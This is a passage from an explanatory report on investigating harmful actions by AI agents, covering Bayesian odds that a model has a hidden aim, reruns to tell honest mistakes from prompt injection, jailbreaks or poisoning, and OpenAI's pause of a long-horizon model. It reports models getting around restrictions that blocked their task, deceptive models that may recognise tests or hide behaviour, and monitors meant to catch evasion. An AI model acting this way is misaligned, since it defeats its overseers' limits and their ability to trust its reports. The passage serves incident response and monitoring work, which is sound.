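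Signs of a hidden aim can also be misleading, since a false account of the work can come from a model with no hidden aim. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a hidden aim, and that a certain suspicious statement appears in tests of half of those models and 1% of the others. After seeing the statement, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00999) ≈ 5%.

A 5% chance that the model is deceptive is easily enough to justify removing its access to important systems during an investigation, though not enough to conclude that it is deceptive. The investigators shouldn't rely on the model's explanation or ask a copy of it to review the records. Training the model to stop the one behaviour they caught may make it better at hiding.

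### When nobody knows the cause

Investigators should save the evidence before anyone repairs the system. They need the full record of the session, the exact model version and settings, the files the agent read, and a copy of the affected data. They can then rerun the agent many times on an isolated copy, changing one thing at a time as Wang and colleagues did.

| What stops the harm in most reruns | Likely cause |
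|---|---|
| Nothing needs to change, because the harm seldom returns | Chance slip, or a deceptive model that recognised the test |
| Correcting a fact, such as a database label | Honest mistake |
| Stating clearly what the user hasn't authorised | Overeager action |
| Removing an instruction from a document | Prompt injection |
| Rewording the user's request without changing its meaning | Jailbreak or trigger phrase |
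| Using an unrelated model, when related models still do harm | Poisoned data or a side effect of training |

These results only suggest a cause, and a failure can have several. A different model might also avoid an honest mistake by being more careful, so investigators should check the facts and documents first.

Small differences may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues compare harm rates with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a gap at least as large if the change had no effect. If the agent does harm in 3 of 20 reruns before a change and 1 of 20 after it, that probability is about 30%, so the investigators need more reruns. By the rule of three, even after 15 reruns without harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

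Meanwhile, the operator should respond in a way that is reasonable whatever the cause turns out to be. It should stop the action, withdraw the agent's credentials for the affected system, and pause other agents that use the same model for similar work. It should restore lost data from a copy the agent couldn't reach, but only after the agent's access has ended, or the data could be lost again.

Pausing an agent can also cause harm. Stopping it halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable, so the company should plan safe stopping points. An attacker might also set off alarms to shut down a service. A good compromise is often to let the agent keep reading and drafting but block it from changing live data. If secrets may have leaked, the company should also cut off the agent's network access.

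### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model sometimes looked for ways around restrictions that blocked its task, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI paused the model after seeing this behaviour, which its existing tests had not revealed.

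OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. It had noticed its models forgetting instructions more during long sessions, so it trained the new model to remember them better. Part of the problem was therefore apparently forgetfulness, which more training could reduce. The behaviour served the user's task, so it was closer to overeagerness than to deliberate deception.

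The company also changed its monitor to review the whole session instead of only single actions. The new monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a security boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations and ran the model in them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

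This is a good example of a response that didn't depend on settling the cause first. But OpenAI doesn't report its miss rate or how many cases it replayed, so outsiders can't tell how much the risk fell. After the attack on Hugging Face that month, the company also said in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

### Why replays are imperfect tests

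In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a replayed model may not repeat the unwanted action, because its choices are partly random and the reconstruction isn't exact. If it behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch. Suppose a team replays 20 incidents, the model misbehaves in eight, and the monitor catches all eight. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%.

If the team counted all 20 replays as successes for the monitor, it would get a bound of about 14%, which is far too optimistic.

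Recreating the original environment is especially difficult for agents. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tests new models by having them answer real conversations from earlier use. Its hardest cases involve tools, because a faithful test may need to recreate external systems that have since changed, such as a database with new records or a website that has moved.

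Teams often replace tools with simulated ones so that a test can't do real damage. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this approach for customer service agents. The approach can run 100 test conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls before release. But tests with simulated tools don't cover lasting changes or side effects in the real systems. For example, if a simulated test runner only reports "all tests passed", a replay of the Replit accident would not reveal that the tests wipe live records.

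A replay set also contains only failures that somebody noticed, and the developers have usually designed their fixes around them. A team can set some incidents aside until the fixes are finished, as Apollo Research did with its second set of attacks on auto mode. The team can also run the new monitor on the original records, which are certain to contain the harmful action. The records can't show what the agent would do after a block, so this works best alongside live replays.

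Incident tests remain useful after the investigation ends, because a new model may bring back an old failure. Wang and colleagues estimate that running their whole collection costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. At that price, a company can afford to repeat its incident tests before every update.
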